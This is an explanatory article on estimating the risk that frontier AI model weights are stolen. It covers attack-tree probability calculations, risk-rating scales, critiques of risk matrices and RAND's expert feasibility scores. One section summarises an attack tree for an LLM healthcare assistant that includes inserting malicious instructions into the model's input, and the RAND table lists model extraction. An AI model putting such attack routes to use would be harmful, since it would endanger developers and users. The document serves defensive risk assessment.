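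Analysts also disagree about whether to assume that the attacker tries everything. The survey by Kordy and colleagues describes work by Yager, who linked two ways of calculating the probability of success to two types of attacker. He thought it unrealistic in most situations to assume the first type, who tries everything, and proposed a second, who chooses the action most likely to succeed. On the example tree, the second attacker has an 8% chance of success.

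Cost is one reason why an attacker might stop short of trying everything. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) points out that once steps can fail, an attacker may gain by attempting steps that would be redundant if every step were sure to work. With the invented costs above, and assuming that the attacker pays in advance for every step it attempts, the options include:

| Steps attempted | Cost | Chance of success |
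|---|---|---|
| Intrusion only (a1, a2, a3) | 9 | 8.0% |
| Intrusion and insider (a1, a2, a3, b1) | 15 | 11.6% |
| All five | 23 | 12.2% |

Adding the insider to the intrusion costs 6 more and raises the chance of success by 3.6 percentage points. Adding the supplier as well costs another 8 but raises the chance by only about half a point. An attacker with a limited budget would probably leave the supplier out, so 11.6% may be a better estimate than 12.2% of the chance that a single well-planned operation succeeds.

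### Why shared steps cause errors

An extreme case shows the error in the path-by-path calculation. If every step except a3 were certain to succeed, the theft would depend on a3 alone and have a 20% chance of success. Combining the three paths with the OR rule instead gives 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

Suppose two paths both need step *x*, and one also needs *y* while the other needs *z*. The correct chance of success is *x*(*y* + *z* − *yz*), which equals *xy* + *xz* − *xyz*. Combining the paths separately gives *xy* + *xz* − *x*²*yz*. Because *x*² is smaller than *x* when *x* is between 0 and 1, the second calculation subtracts too little for the cases in which both paths succeed, so its total is too high.

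Mauw and Oostdijk require the AND rule to distribute over the OR rule, as multiplication does over addition. Otherwise, two trees that describe the same attacks can produce different values. The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition because *x* + min(*y*, *z*) equals min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*). The total chance of success doesn't, which is why the factored tree gives 12.2% and the separate paths give 17.0%. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) therefore distinguishes the total attack probability from the probability of the most likely attack, which does meet the condition.

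Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defending against every attack as an example of a failure. Blocking one step stops an attack that needs several, so the defender takes the minimum cost at an AND node. At an OR node it has to stop every alternative, so it adds the costs. Suppose blocking a1, b1 or c1 costs the developer 4 each, blocking a2 costs 5 and blocking a3 costs 6. The separate paths give 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while the factored tree gives 6, the cost of blocking a3 once. A developer that budgeted path by path would think it needed twice as much money as it does.

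Even a rule that distributes can fail when an AND node joins two branches that share a step. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who needs (*a* or *b*) and also (*b* or *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* cost 3, 2 and 4. Doing *b* once satisfies both branches and costs 2. The bottom-up rule gives 4 because it evaluates each branch separately and so counts *b* twice. The weight-theft tree avoids this error because its shared steps lie on alternative paths, and the attacker takes only one of them.

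Counting a shared step twice doesn't change the minimum skill an attack requires, because an attacker skilled enough to perform the step once can perform it again. It also doesn't change the time of the fastest attack when steps can run in parallel. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple bottom-up method gives the right answer for both measures, however many steps the paths share.

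### Binary decision diagrams

Factoring worked for the example tree because each step then appeared only once in the expression. Some trees can't be factored this way, such as the version that splits a3 into a network exit (n), open to any attacker, and a physical exit (p), open only to an insider. Every arrangement of ANDs and ORs for that tree repeats at least one step.

A binary decision diagram solves this by replacing the tree with a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether one step succeeds. Each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, marked 1 if the attacker reaches the goal and 0 if not. As *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) explains for equipment failures, the analyst labels the "yes" line with the step's probability *p* and the "no" line with 1 − *p*, then calculates the probability of ending at 1. No route includes the same step twice, so no step's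 probability is counted twice. The routes are mutually exclusive, so the analyst can add their probabilities.

For the original tree, with questions in the order a3, b1, a2, a1, c1, three routes end in a theft:

| Outcomes along the route | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| a3 and b1 succeed | 0.2 × 0.3 | 6.00% |
| a3 succeeds, b1 fails, a2 and a1 succeed | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 5.60% |
| a3 succeeds, b1 fails, a2 succeeds, a1 fails, c1 succeeds | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.56% |
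| Total | | 12.16% |

The tree with two exits is no harder to calculate if the analyst treats the cases with and without insider access separately. In this example, the network exit (n) keeps its earlier probability of 0.2, and the physical exit (p) has a probability of 0.1. The insider has access with probability 0.3. In that case the attacker can use either exit, and at least one works with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. Without insider access, the attacker needs both the network exit and one of the other ways to the weight store, which has probability 0.2 × 0.44, or 0.088. The total is 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.088, or 14.6%. Including the physical exit, which the coarser tree left out, adds 2.4 percentage points.

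Engineers already used these diagrams to calculate the failure probabilities of fault trees. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) presented a general version for attack trees, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extended it the next year. Their method also handles cost, time and the most likely attack. It starts from the end points of the diagram and calculates a value for each question.

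The number of questions in a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaf steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice the diagrams are often compact, though their size depends heavily on the order of the questions. An analyst can save work by separately calculating any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its own top node.

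### What hardening one step achieves

With a correct total, the analyst can test how much each defence would help. Suppose the developer can halve the attacker's chance of success at any one step:

| Step | Its chance before and after | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.2% |
| a3, moving the data out | 0.2 → 0.1 | 6.1% |
| a2, reaching the weight store | 0.5 → 0.25 | 9.1% |
| a1, foothold | 0.8 → 0.4 | 10.5% |
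| b1, insider access | 0.3 → 0.15 | 10.5% |
| c1, supplier compromise | 0.4 → 0.2 | 11.9% |

Halving a3 halves the total, because a3 is a factor in every path. Although gaining a foothold is the easiest step for the attacker, halving its probability, a1, reduces the total by less than two percentage points, because the other two paths don't need a foothold. Taking 15 points off the chance of insider access reduces the total as much as taking 40 points off the chance of a foothold.

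The path-by-path calculation would distort this comparison as well as inflate the total. It gives 13.4% after halving a1 and 14.3% after halving b1, which makes the defence against footholds look better although the two are equal.

These comparisons still leave out the price of the defences. Halving a3 is the best option if all five defences cost the same, but a3 may be the most expensive to halve for a developer that serves customers.

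### Moving to another path

Hardening a single step also has a limited effect on the attacker's cost. Suppose the developer makes the foothold harder to gain, raising the cost of a1 from 2 to 10. The intrusion path now costs 17 instead of 9, but the insider path still costs 10, so an attacker looking for the cheapest route switches to it. The minimum cost of stealing the weights rises by only 1, from 9 to 10, although the foothold costs 8 more.

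At $100,000 a unit, the cheapest theft has risen from $900,000 to $1 million, which is still within the budget that RAND gives a criminal syndicate. The developer could have achieved the same increase by raising a1 from 2 to 3, which makes the intrusion and insider paths cost the same. Spending more to prevent footholds would not raise the cost of the cheapest theft further until the insider path also became more expensive. Adding 8 to a3 raises the cost of every path by 8 units and brings the cheapest theft to 17 units.

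The likeliest-path figure behaves similarly. Halving a1 cuts the intrusion path's chance of success from 8% to 4%, but an attacker who can take only one path now chooses the insider path, at 6%. The defence therefore reduces that attacker's chance by two percentage points, not four.

Both calculations assume that the attacker knows the alternatives and can use them. An attacker who hasn't noticed the new defences may keep trying and failing to gain a foothold, which would give the developer their full benefit for a while. A gang abroad may be unable to recruit an employee at any realistic price, which would rule out the insider path. A state agency that already has a foothold pays nothing more for a1, which brings its intrusion path down to 7.

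Pieters and Davarynejad (2015), in *Calculating adversarial risk from attack trees*, use a less rigid model in which the probability that an attacker chooses a scenario depends on how attractive it is compared with the others available. In this kind of model, making footholds harder to gain moves some attackers, but not all, to the insider path. The analyst then has to judge what attackers find attractive, because the tree doesn't include that information.

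Pieters and Davarynejad also criticise existing methods for treating a step's cost and its chance of success as independent. An attacker who spends more on a step usually has a better chance of completing it. The table of steps attempted gives each step a fixed price and a fixed chance, so it understates the options of a rich attacker, who could put the 8 units for the supplier into a better attempt at moving the data out.

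### When steps are not independent

All the totals so far assume that the steps are independent. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of fault trees because it does not always hold, even though fault trees describe equipment failures that no attacker is trying to cause. If the analyst drops the assumption and knows nothing about how the steps are related, the values for single steps give only a range for the total.

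For an AND node with *n* children, the chance of success lies between max(0, Σ*p* − (*n* − 1)) and the smallest *p*, where Σ*p* is the sum of the children's chances of success. It can't be higher than the smallest *p* because the attacker has to complete the hardest step, and it reaches that value if the other steps always succeed whenever the hardest one does. It falls to the lower limit when the steps' failures overlap as little as possible, because the chance that at least one step fails is then as high as it can be.

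The steps on the intrusion path have chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. These sum to 1.5, which is less than 2, so the lower limit on the path's chance of success is 0. The upper limit is 0.2, the smallest of the three chances. The 8% from multiplication is one value in that range. Ranges are narrower where defences are weak, so the independence assumption matters most for well-defended systems, where the individual chances are low. For example, two steps with a 90% chance each succeed together between 80% and 90% of the time, whatever the relation between them.

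The range for the whole example tree is also 0 to 20%, because every path needs a3. Halving the chance that a3 succeeds lowers the upper limit for the whole theft to 10%, while halving the chance of a foothold leaves it at 20%. This supports protecting a3 without assuming that the steps are independent.

The true probability of completing a path is probably higher than the product of its step probabilities, because the same people attempt every step. A team skilled enough to reach the weight store unnoticed is probably also good at moving data out. The defender doesn't know how skilled the team is, so learning that it has completed one step should raise the defender's estimate of its chances on the rest.

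Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that for each type of attacker the steps are independent. The averages in the last column are the values used throughout:

| | Strong attacker | Weak attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, foothold | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| a2, reaching the weight store | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| a3, moving the data out | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| b1, insider access | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
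| c1, supplier compromise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance on the intrusion path | 26.6% | 0.7% | 13.6% |
| Chance of theft by any path | 30.8% | 1.4% | 16.1% |

Multiplying the average values for the intrusion path gave 8%, but the average of the two attackers' chances is 13.6%. Most of the successes come from the strong attacker, who does well at all three steps. Shared skill has the opposite effect at an OR node, because alternatives help less if they tend to fail together. The chance of either a foothold or a compromised supplier, for example, falls from 88% to 85%. In this tree the effect on the AND nodes is larger, so the total rises from 12.2% to 16.1%. Neither total is close to the chance for either type of attacker, so a developer that can tell which type it is likely to face should calculate the two chances separately.

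Steps can also be connected in ways other than skill. An intruder who gains a foothold clumsily may alert the developer, which then watches outgoing data more closely and makes a3 harder. An analyst can allow for this by defining each value as the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps on its path have succeeded. Multiplying these values then gives the path's exact chance of success, even if the steps aren't independent. But a3 may now need a different value on each path, since an employee authorised to handle the weights may find it easier to move them out than an intruder would. If a3 has a 0.4 chance of success for the insider, the insider path succeeds 12% of the time and replaces intrusion as the path most likely to succeed.

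Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of one event can depend on the outcomes of others, can represent all these connections. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg note that these networks generalise fault trees. Bayesian networks also need more numbers, with up to 31 probabilities for five steps that may all affect one another, compared with five if the steps are independent.

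## The case for rating likelihood and impact on scales

A full calculation for even a five-step tree can require 31 probabilities, and a developer has rarely measured any of them. Many security teams therefore rate likelihood and impact separately, with levels such as "low" or 4 out of 5, and combine the two ratings by a fixed rule. The common methods differ in what they rate and how they combine the ratings, and some work much better for weight theft than others.

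### From an attacker's intent to a risk level

In the method NIST describes, the assessor rates the attacker on three five-level scales: capability (expertise and resources), intent (what the attacker wants to do and how much it minds being noticed) and targeting (how specifically it pursues this organisation). The assessor uses these ratings to judge how likely the attacker is to start an attack within a stated period, and then rates how likely the attack, once started, is to cause harm. One table combines these two likelihoods into an overall likelihood, and a second combines that with impact into a level of risk.

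Suppose a developer rates a foreign intelligence agency that wants its weights (all the ratings here are invented). Capability and targeting are both very high. Intent is only moderate, because NIST gives that rating to attackers who quietly look for sensitive information, and reserves the top two levels for those who want to impede or destroy the organisation's core work, or to be in a position to do so later. NIST gives no formula for combining the three ratings, so the assessor uses judgement and rates the likelihood of an attempt this year as "high". The defences are good, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is "low". In the first table, "high" and "low" combine to give a moderate overall likelihood. In the second, a moderate likelihood and a very high impact give a high risk. If better defences reduced the chance of success to "very low", the risk would fall to moderate.

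NIST also attaches numbers to the five levels: 0–4, 5–20, 21–79, 80–95 and 96–100. It explains in a footnote that these are scores rather than percentages, and that assessors assign them from evidence, experience and judgement. If they were percentages, the example's "high" chance of an attempt (80–95%) and "low" chance of success (5–20%) would give a 4–19% chance of a successful theft. That is no higher than the "low" band, but NIST's table gives "moderate".

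In *Scales*, a set of university slides, Stølen (2021) criticises a likelihood scale that runs from "rare" to "guaranteed" without stating a time period. NIST requires likelihood ratings to state one. It also warns that attackers respond to defences by waiting, choosing another target, adding resources or changing their method. A developer that improves its defences should therefore reassess both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds.

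### Averaging many small ratings

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, divides likelihood into eight factors, four describing the attackers and four describing the weakness they would exploit. The assessor picks an option for each factor, worth between 0 and 9 points, and takes the average. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The assessor rates impact in the same way, then looks up the two ratings in a three-by-three grid to find the severity of the risk.

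For the same intelligence agency, an assessor might choose:

| Factor | Option chosen (invented example) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the attackers | Security penetration skills | 9 |
| Motive | High reward | 9 |
| Opportunity | Full access or expensive resources required | 0 |
| Size of the group | Smallest on the list | 2 |
| Ease of discovering the weakness | Difficult | 3 |
| Ease of exploiting it | Difficult | 3 |
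| Awareness of it among attackers | Hidden | 4 |
| Chance of detection | Logged and reviewed | 3 |
| Average | Medium | 4.1 |

Averaging lets a high value for one factor make up for a low value for another, but attacks don't work that way. Needing expensive resources would stop a hobbyist, yet it lowers the average by at most about one point. The factor for group size also fits poorly. It makes sense for a website flaw that any of millions of people might try to exploit, but a single capable agency is enough to steal a model.

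The points for skill have caused a long argument. On OWASP's discussion page *Talk:How to value the real risk*, a contributor imagined an exploit that a baby could carry out with one click. Such an attack should have the highest likelihood, but a group with no technical skills gets only one point for skill. Likelihood rises with the skill the attackers have but falls with the skill the attack needs. OWASP now opens its guidance with a disclaimer about the dispute, says it will not accept further edits on the matter, and refers readers to alternatives, including NIST's guide.

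### Rating the flaw or the effort

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a single software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, its exploitability score depends on how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a legitimate user has to do something first. Each answer has a fixed weight, and the formula multiplies them:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

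*CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US National Vulnerability Database, gives a flaw one score for ease of attack and another for impact. The easiest attack scores 3.9. The impact score covers loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and has a maximum of about 5.9. For a flaw whose effects stay within one security domain, the equations add the two scores, cap the sum at 10 and round it up to one decimal place.

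None of these inputs measures whether anyone will attack. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that manages the system, states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Users can adjust the score for current events and for their own organisation, but NVD doesn't supply those adjustments. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) similarly warns that the ratings in OWASP's list of web application risks leave out how likely an attacker is and the actual impact on the reader's business.

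Car manufacturers have a method that rates the effort an attack takes. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, calls this effort "attack potential". The engineer gives points for five factors and adds them up:

| Factor | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several experts: 8 |
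| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several bespoke tools: 9 |

In the standard's example values, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A theft that would take an OC4 operation, with 100 specialists and a year to work, scores 27 points on time and expertise alone, so it rates "very low" before the engineer considers the other three factors. A theft that only an OC5 operation could manage gets the same rating, although OC5's budget is a hundred times larger. This is reasonable for cars, since few people will spend a year and $10 million to break into one, but for frontier weights the lowest band contains the attackers that developers worry about most.

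Scales written for AI systems can have the same problem. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Risk Scoring*, a guide to threats against AI agents, gives nation-state attackers as an example in its "Unlikely" band because such attacks need a sophisticated attacker and several control failures at once. Those reasons show how hard the attack is, but they don't establish how rarely a capable state will try it.

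Scales can also make attackers look too capable. In *Incorporating Attacker Capabilities in Risk Estimation and Mitigation*, ben Othmane, Ranchal and colleagues argue that existing methods assume, often wrongly, that an attacker with enough time, tools and skill can carry out a given attack.

### CVSS scores on an attack–defence tree

All these methods rate one weakness or one scenario at a time, but a theft of weights usually takes several steps. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) combines CVSS with attack–defence trees, which show the attacker's steps and the measures against them. Its case study is a healthcare assistant built on a large language model, with one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and blocking access to them.

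Nagaraja and Bahsi give each leaf step only an exploitability score, which they take from a published software vulnerability that resembles the step. Where an attack on a language model has no direct equivalent, they adapt the nearest match. An OR node takes its children's highest score, since the attacker can choose the easiest option, and an AND node takes the lowest, since the attacker must complete the hardest step. They rate impact only at the root, because rating it at every step would count the same harm several times. For example, gaining control of a user's session is equally exploitable wherever it appears, but it can lead to more than one of the three goals, and the harm depends on which goal the attacker reaches.

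In one branch, the attacker takes control of what reaches the model and then inserts malicious instructions. The five ways to take control score 3.89, 2.84, 2.84, 2.22 and 2.07, so the OR node takes the highest score, 3.89. Inserting the instructions also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding the impact score for corrupted medical guidance, 3.60, gives 7.5 after rounding up, which CVSS labels "high".

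Defences change the answers to the CVSS questions. Strong multi-factor authentication reduces the score for hijacking a user's account from 2.84 to 1.23, and short-lived session tokens reduce it further, to 0.71. But as in the weight-theft tree, defending against only one of several alternative attacks achieves little. If a developer adopts only these two measures, the branch still scores 7.5, because the attacker can instead take over the user's machine, an attack that scores 3.89.

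One of the rules can lower a step's score because of a defence that the attacker can avoid. The second step is assigned the most common complexity among the ways of achieving the first, and a tie counts as high complexity. Nagaraja and Bahsi give an example with two easy ways in. When the defender makes one of them harder, the tie raises the second step's complexity to high, and its score under the standard CVSS weights falls from 2.8 to 1.6, even though the other way in is as easy as before.

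Taking the lowest score at an AND node also ignores the number of steps. A path with three steps that each score 2.0 gets the same score as a path with one such step. If the steps had probabilities instead, three independent steps at 50% each would have only a 12.5% chance of all succeeding. The method also does not count alerts, logging or audits, because CVSS measures how hard an exploit is and these controls mainly help the defender respond. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this and treat such controls separately. Leaving them out would be a serious omission for weights, since moving a very large file takes time and a developer that notices may be able to stop the transfer.

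Rating impact at the root of the tree partly suits weight theft, because every path ends with the same file outside the company. But that rating can't help a developer choose between the paths, and the harm varies with the thief. A state would probably keep its copy secret, while a disgruntled employee might publish the weights. A developer could follow Nagaraja and Bahsi and draw separate trees for the goals "a state holds a secret copy" and "the weights are public", each with its own impact rating.

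### Rating the impact of stolen weights

General-purpose impact scales tend to underrate the theft of model weights, because copying a file doesn't damage it. On OWASP's technical factors, an assessor could give confidentiality the maximum of 9, integrity and availability the minimum of 1 each, and traceability 7. The average is 4.5, a medium impact, for the theft of what may be the company's most valuable asset. In CVSS, a flaw that exposes all the weights but leaves them intact and available scores at most 7.5, or 8.6 under the formula for flaws whose effects spread beyond one security domain, and both scores are below the 9.0 needed for a "critical" rating.

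OWASP tells assessors to use business impact where they can, and to add factors that suit the organisation, such as loss of life for a military application. An AI developer would have to add factors, because the standard business factors, apart from privacy, cover only harm to the company, and the highest rating for financial damage is bankruptcy. NIST's examples of impact are broader and include loss of intellectual property and harm to national security.

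A scale designed for stolen weights would need to cover at least three things that vary from one theft to another:

| What the assessor considers | Lower impact | Higher impact |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Little more than models that anyone can download | Dangerous tasks that no freely available model can do |
| Who holds the copy | A gang with few chips and a narrow purpose | A state with plenty of chips, or everyone, if the thief publishes |
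| How long it stays valuable | A comparable free model is weeks away | No comparable model is likely for years |

The assessor should rate what the model can do without the developer's safeguards and compare that with what the thief could get elsewhere. If a free model is nearly as good, the theft may cost the developer a lot of money but add little to the danger for everyone else.

A developer can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, so the thief can pass it on long after the developer has repaired the breach. An assessor who rates only what the original thief is likely to do will miss some of the harm, and the later holders are the hardest part to predict.

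The money a thief saves by stealing a model, however, shrinks as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model of given ability falls fourfold each year, as it has for models at the level of GPT-4, a model that would cost $400 million to reproduce today (an invented figure) would cost $100 million in a year and $25 million in two. The danger may not shrink as fast, because a few months may be enough to do serious damage with a capability that nobody else has. NIST suggests giving a time period for impact as well as for likelihood, and for weights the choice of period could change the rating by a level or more.

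### What the top band hides

Any scale with a fixed number of levels has a top level with no upper limit. NIST's second-highest level of impact covers an event with "a severe or catastrophic adverse effect", and its highest covers an event with several such effects. The definitions don't distinguish a catastrophe for one company from one for a country. Agentic Threat Modeling's highest impact level similarly includes both safety-critical failures and action by a regulator.

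Suppose a developer calls any loss above $1 billion "catastrophic" and gives it a 5. The theft of one model would cost the company $2 billion in lost business. The theft of another would let attackers cause $200 billion of damage to other people. If each has a 1% chance of happening this year, the expected losses are $20 million and $2 billion. Both thefts have the same likelihood and the same impact on the scale, so they get the same risk rating. Yet spending $50 million to prevent the first would cost more than the expected loss, while spending it to prevent the second would be a bargain. (All these figures are invented.)

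The scale also hides progress. If the developer finds a way to reduce the worst outcome from $200 billion to $20 billion, the impact rating stays at 5. A manager who has to show lower scores gets no credit for this and may do better by spending on a minor risk close to the edge of its band.

### Why organisations use scales

Rating scales are appealing partly because they are quick to use. For *LLM in the Middle*, a review of security threats to systems built on language models, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) screened 2,003 papers and kept 198 that propose attacks or defences. They give each type of threat a severity level, because organisations have limited resources and need to know which threats to deal with first. Estimating a careful probability for every item on a list like that would take too long. NIST accepts that a numerical assessment is sometimes not worth the experts' time,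 and recommends rough qualitative ratings for an early assessment, when little information is available.

Scales also give people a common vocabulary. An engineer, a lawyer and a chief executive can all discuss whether an insider threat is "high" without knowing how to combine probabilities. When two people disagree about a rating, they can at least find the factor on which they differ. OWASP goes further and says that a rating system "will save time and eliminate arguing about priorities", which is optimistic because people disagree about OWASP's own skill ratings.

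An outsider can check a rating if the assessor records how they reached it. As a condition of using CVSS, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the individual answers behind it. NIST recommends writing down the reason for each rating and giving clear definitions or examples for each level, because otherwise experts who rely on their own experience may reach very different results. Written reasons show where raters disagree, although they don't ensure agreement. They also help a company that reassesses its risks a year later, when the people who chose the original ratings may have left.

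Defenders of scales can also use Herley's reply to people who reject probabilities, which is that the developer compares the risks anyway but doesn't write the judgement down. If every risk must be rated on the same scale, a team that wants money for its project has to say where that project ranks against the others.

These arguments are mainly about organisation. Scales are convenient and leave a record, but a company could get both benefits from a ranking that is wrong. OWASP advises users to tune the points until the results match a team of experts' ratings, so the scale summarises the experts' opinions consistently but is no more accurate than those opinions.

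### Cox's critique of risk matrices

The best-known criticism of these methods concerns the last step, in which a grid called a risk matrix turns likelihood and impact into one rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox concluded from a mathematical analysis that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

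Many organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, which can give the same score to risks of very different sizes. In an invented example, frequent minor intrusions have likelihood 5 and impact 2, and the theft of the weights has likelihood 2 and impact 5, so both score 10. If each impact level represents ten times the harm of the level below, level 2 could mean 100 units of harm and level 5 would then mean 100,000. With likelihoods of 0.9 for the intrusions and 0.3 for the theft, the expected harm is 0.9 × 100 = 90 for the intrusions and 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000 for the theft, more than 300 times as much.

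The mistake is multiplying scores that show only order. An impact score of 5 is two and a half times a score of 2, but it represents a thousand times the harm. Replacing the numbers with "high" and "low" doesn't remove the problem, since OWASP's grid gives "medium" both to a high likelihood with a low impact and to a low likelihood with a high impact.

Cox also constructed a case in which the ratings are worse than random. Likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1 on a two-by-two grid, with the dividing lines at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. For every hazard in this case, the two values add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.6 and impact 0.15 is medium, and its expected harm is 0.09. Another with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Every such pair is ranked the wrong way round, because the medium hazards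 all have an expected harm below 0.125 and the low ones are all at or above it. Someone who used the grid to choose between a medium and a low hazard would always deal with the smaller risk first, while someone who tossed a coin would do so only half the time.

This happens when the more likely hazards are also the less harmful ones, which fairly describes a developer's situation. Amateurs probe its systems constantly and rarely get anywhere, while operations that could take the weights are rare. Cox's case is extreme, because real hazards don't lie on a neat line, but matrices generally do badly when more likely hazards tend to be less harmful.

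Ratings are also hard to compare with prices, because a developer can't calculate a payback period from a rating of "medium". OWASP switches from ratings to dollar amounts when it explains that some risks aren't worth fixing. In its example, spending $100,000 to prevent $2,000 of fraud a year would take 50 years to pay back.

### Better matrices, and matrices for screening

Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, rather than abandoning them. He also worked out conditions that a matrix has to meet to avoid the worst errors, such as that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one.

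A grid can combine the two scales without multiplying them, and it can give one more weight than the other. In NIST's table, which gives more weight to impact, a very high likelihood with a low impact is a low risk, while a low likelihood with a very high impact is a moderate one. If an assessor treats NIST's number bands as percentages, the frequent intrusions in the worked case are a low risk and the theft is a high one, which is the right order. But risks of very different sizes can still get the same rating, because a very low likelihood with a very high impact is also "low" in NIST's table. On the same invented figures, a 2% chance of the theft has an expected harm of 2,000, about twenty times that of a near-certain minor intrusion with the same rating.

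In *Improving risk matrices* (2012), E. S. Levine proposed a more thorough repair, in which each level on both scales represents values a fixed multiple higher than the level below. Suppose each level of likelihood and impact covers a tenfold range, with likelihood level 5 for chances between 10% and 100%, level 4 for 1% to 10%, and so on. The assessor now adds the levels, which corresponds to multiplying the underlying likelihood and impact. In the worked case, both risks have likelihood 5 and their impacts are 2 and 5, so they score 7 and 10, and the theft ranks well above the other risk.

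Even this scale can't reliably rank risks that are close together. A 90% chance of 900 units of harm scores 7 and has an expected harm of 810. An 11% chance of 1,100 units scores 8, but its expected harm is only 121. Scores that differ by two or more always give the right order if the ratings are correct. A team using such a scale for weight theft would therefore have to treat a one-point difference as a tie. It would also have to decide whether the yearly chance of theft is nearer 1% or 10%, which takes most of the effort of estimating a probability.

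The other common reply is that matrices are only for screening. The team uses the grid to set aside clearly minor risks and studies the rest by better methods. Errors in the middle of the grid then matter less, because the team studies those risks further. The dangerous error is to discard a large risk because someone rated it very unlikely. Under NIST's table, a theft by a top-priority state operation could be rated "low" for this reason. A developer can prevent this by requiring further study of any risk with the highest impact rating, whatever its likelihood.

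With that rule, a scale is useful for separating the theft of weights from hundreds of lesser problems, such as a defaced website or a stolen laptop that holds nothing important. It is much less useful for comparing ways to steal the same weights. These methods all have the highest impact, so they all pass the screen, and the developer still has to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on defending against intruders, insiders or suppliers.

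## The RAND expert scores for 38 attack vectors

A developer choosing between defences against intruders, insiders and suppliers needs ratings of the attacks themselves. RAND's 2024 table of feasibility scores contains 190 such ratings, one for each of 38 attack vectors in each of the five classes of operation. Although each score stands for a range of probabilities, the table works badly as input for an attack tree, mainly because of what RAND asked its experts to estimate.

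### How RAND produced the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations. Six were government national security staff who specialise in information security, six were prominent in the security industry, and two were specialists in insider threats. So 18 of the 32 had experience inside frontier AI organisations, while only six came from government, where people are more likely to know first-hand what a state operation can do.

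RAND drew the list of vectors mostly from the literature and the experts' suggestions. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used that vector successfully in the real world. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented on them considered emerging but likely, such as several attacks on AI systems, and vectors for which several experts reported cases that aren't public.

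RAND first asked the experts for their own estimates. In later rounds it showed them tentative scores and asked what they would change. It finished with workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. An expert who left a score alone may have agreed with it or had no opinion.

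Some experts answered with ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't calculate true averages. It describes each published score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. It also disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers can't use a vector they have used several times. Excluding these opinions is sensible, but it can only raise scores, because known attacks can only contradict claims that an attack is infeasible.

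The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. The table gives one example from each:

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering (manipulating staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Intentional backdoors in algorithms, protocols or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
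| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks (3) | Side-channel attacks (reading a device's physical emissions, for example) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
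| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

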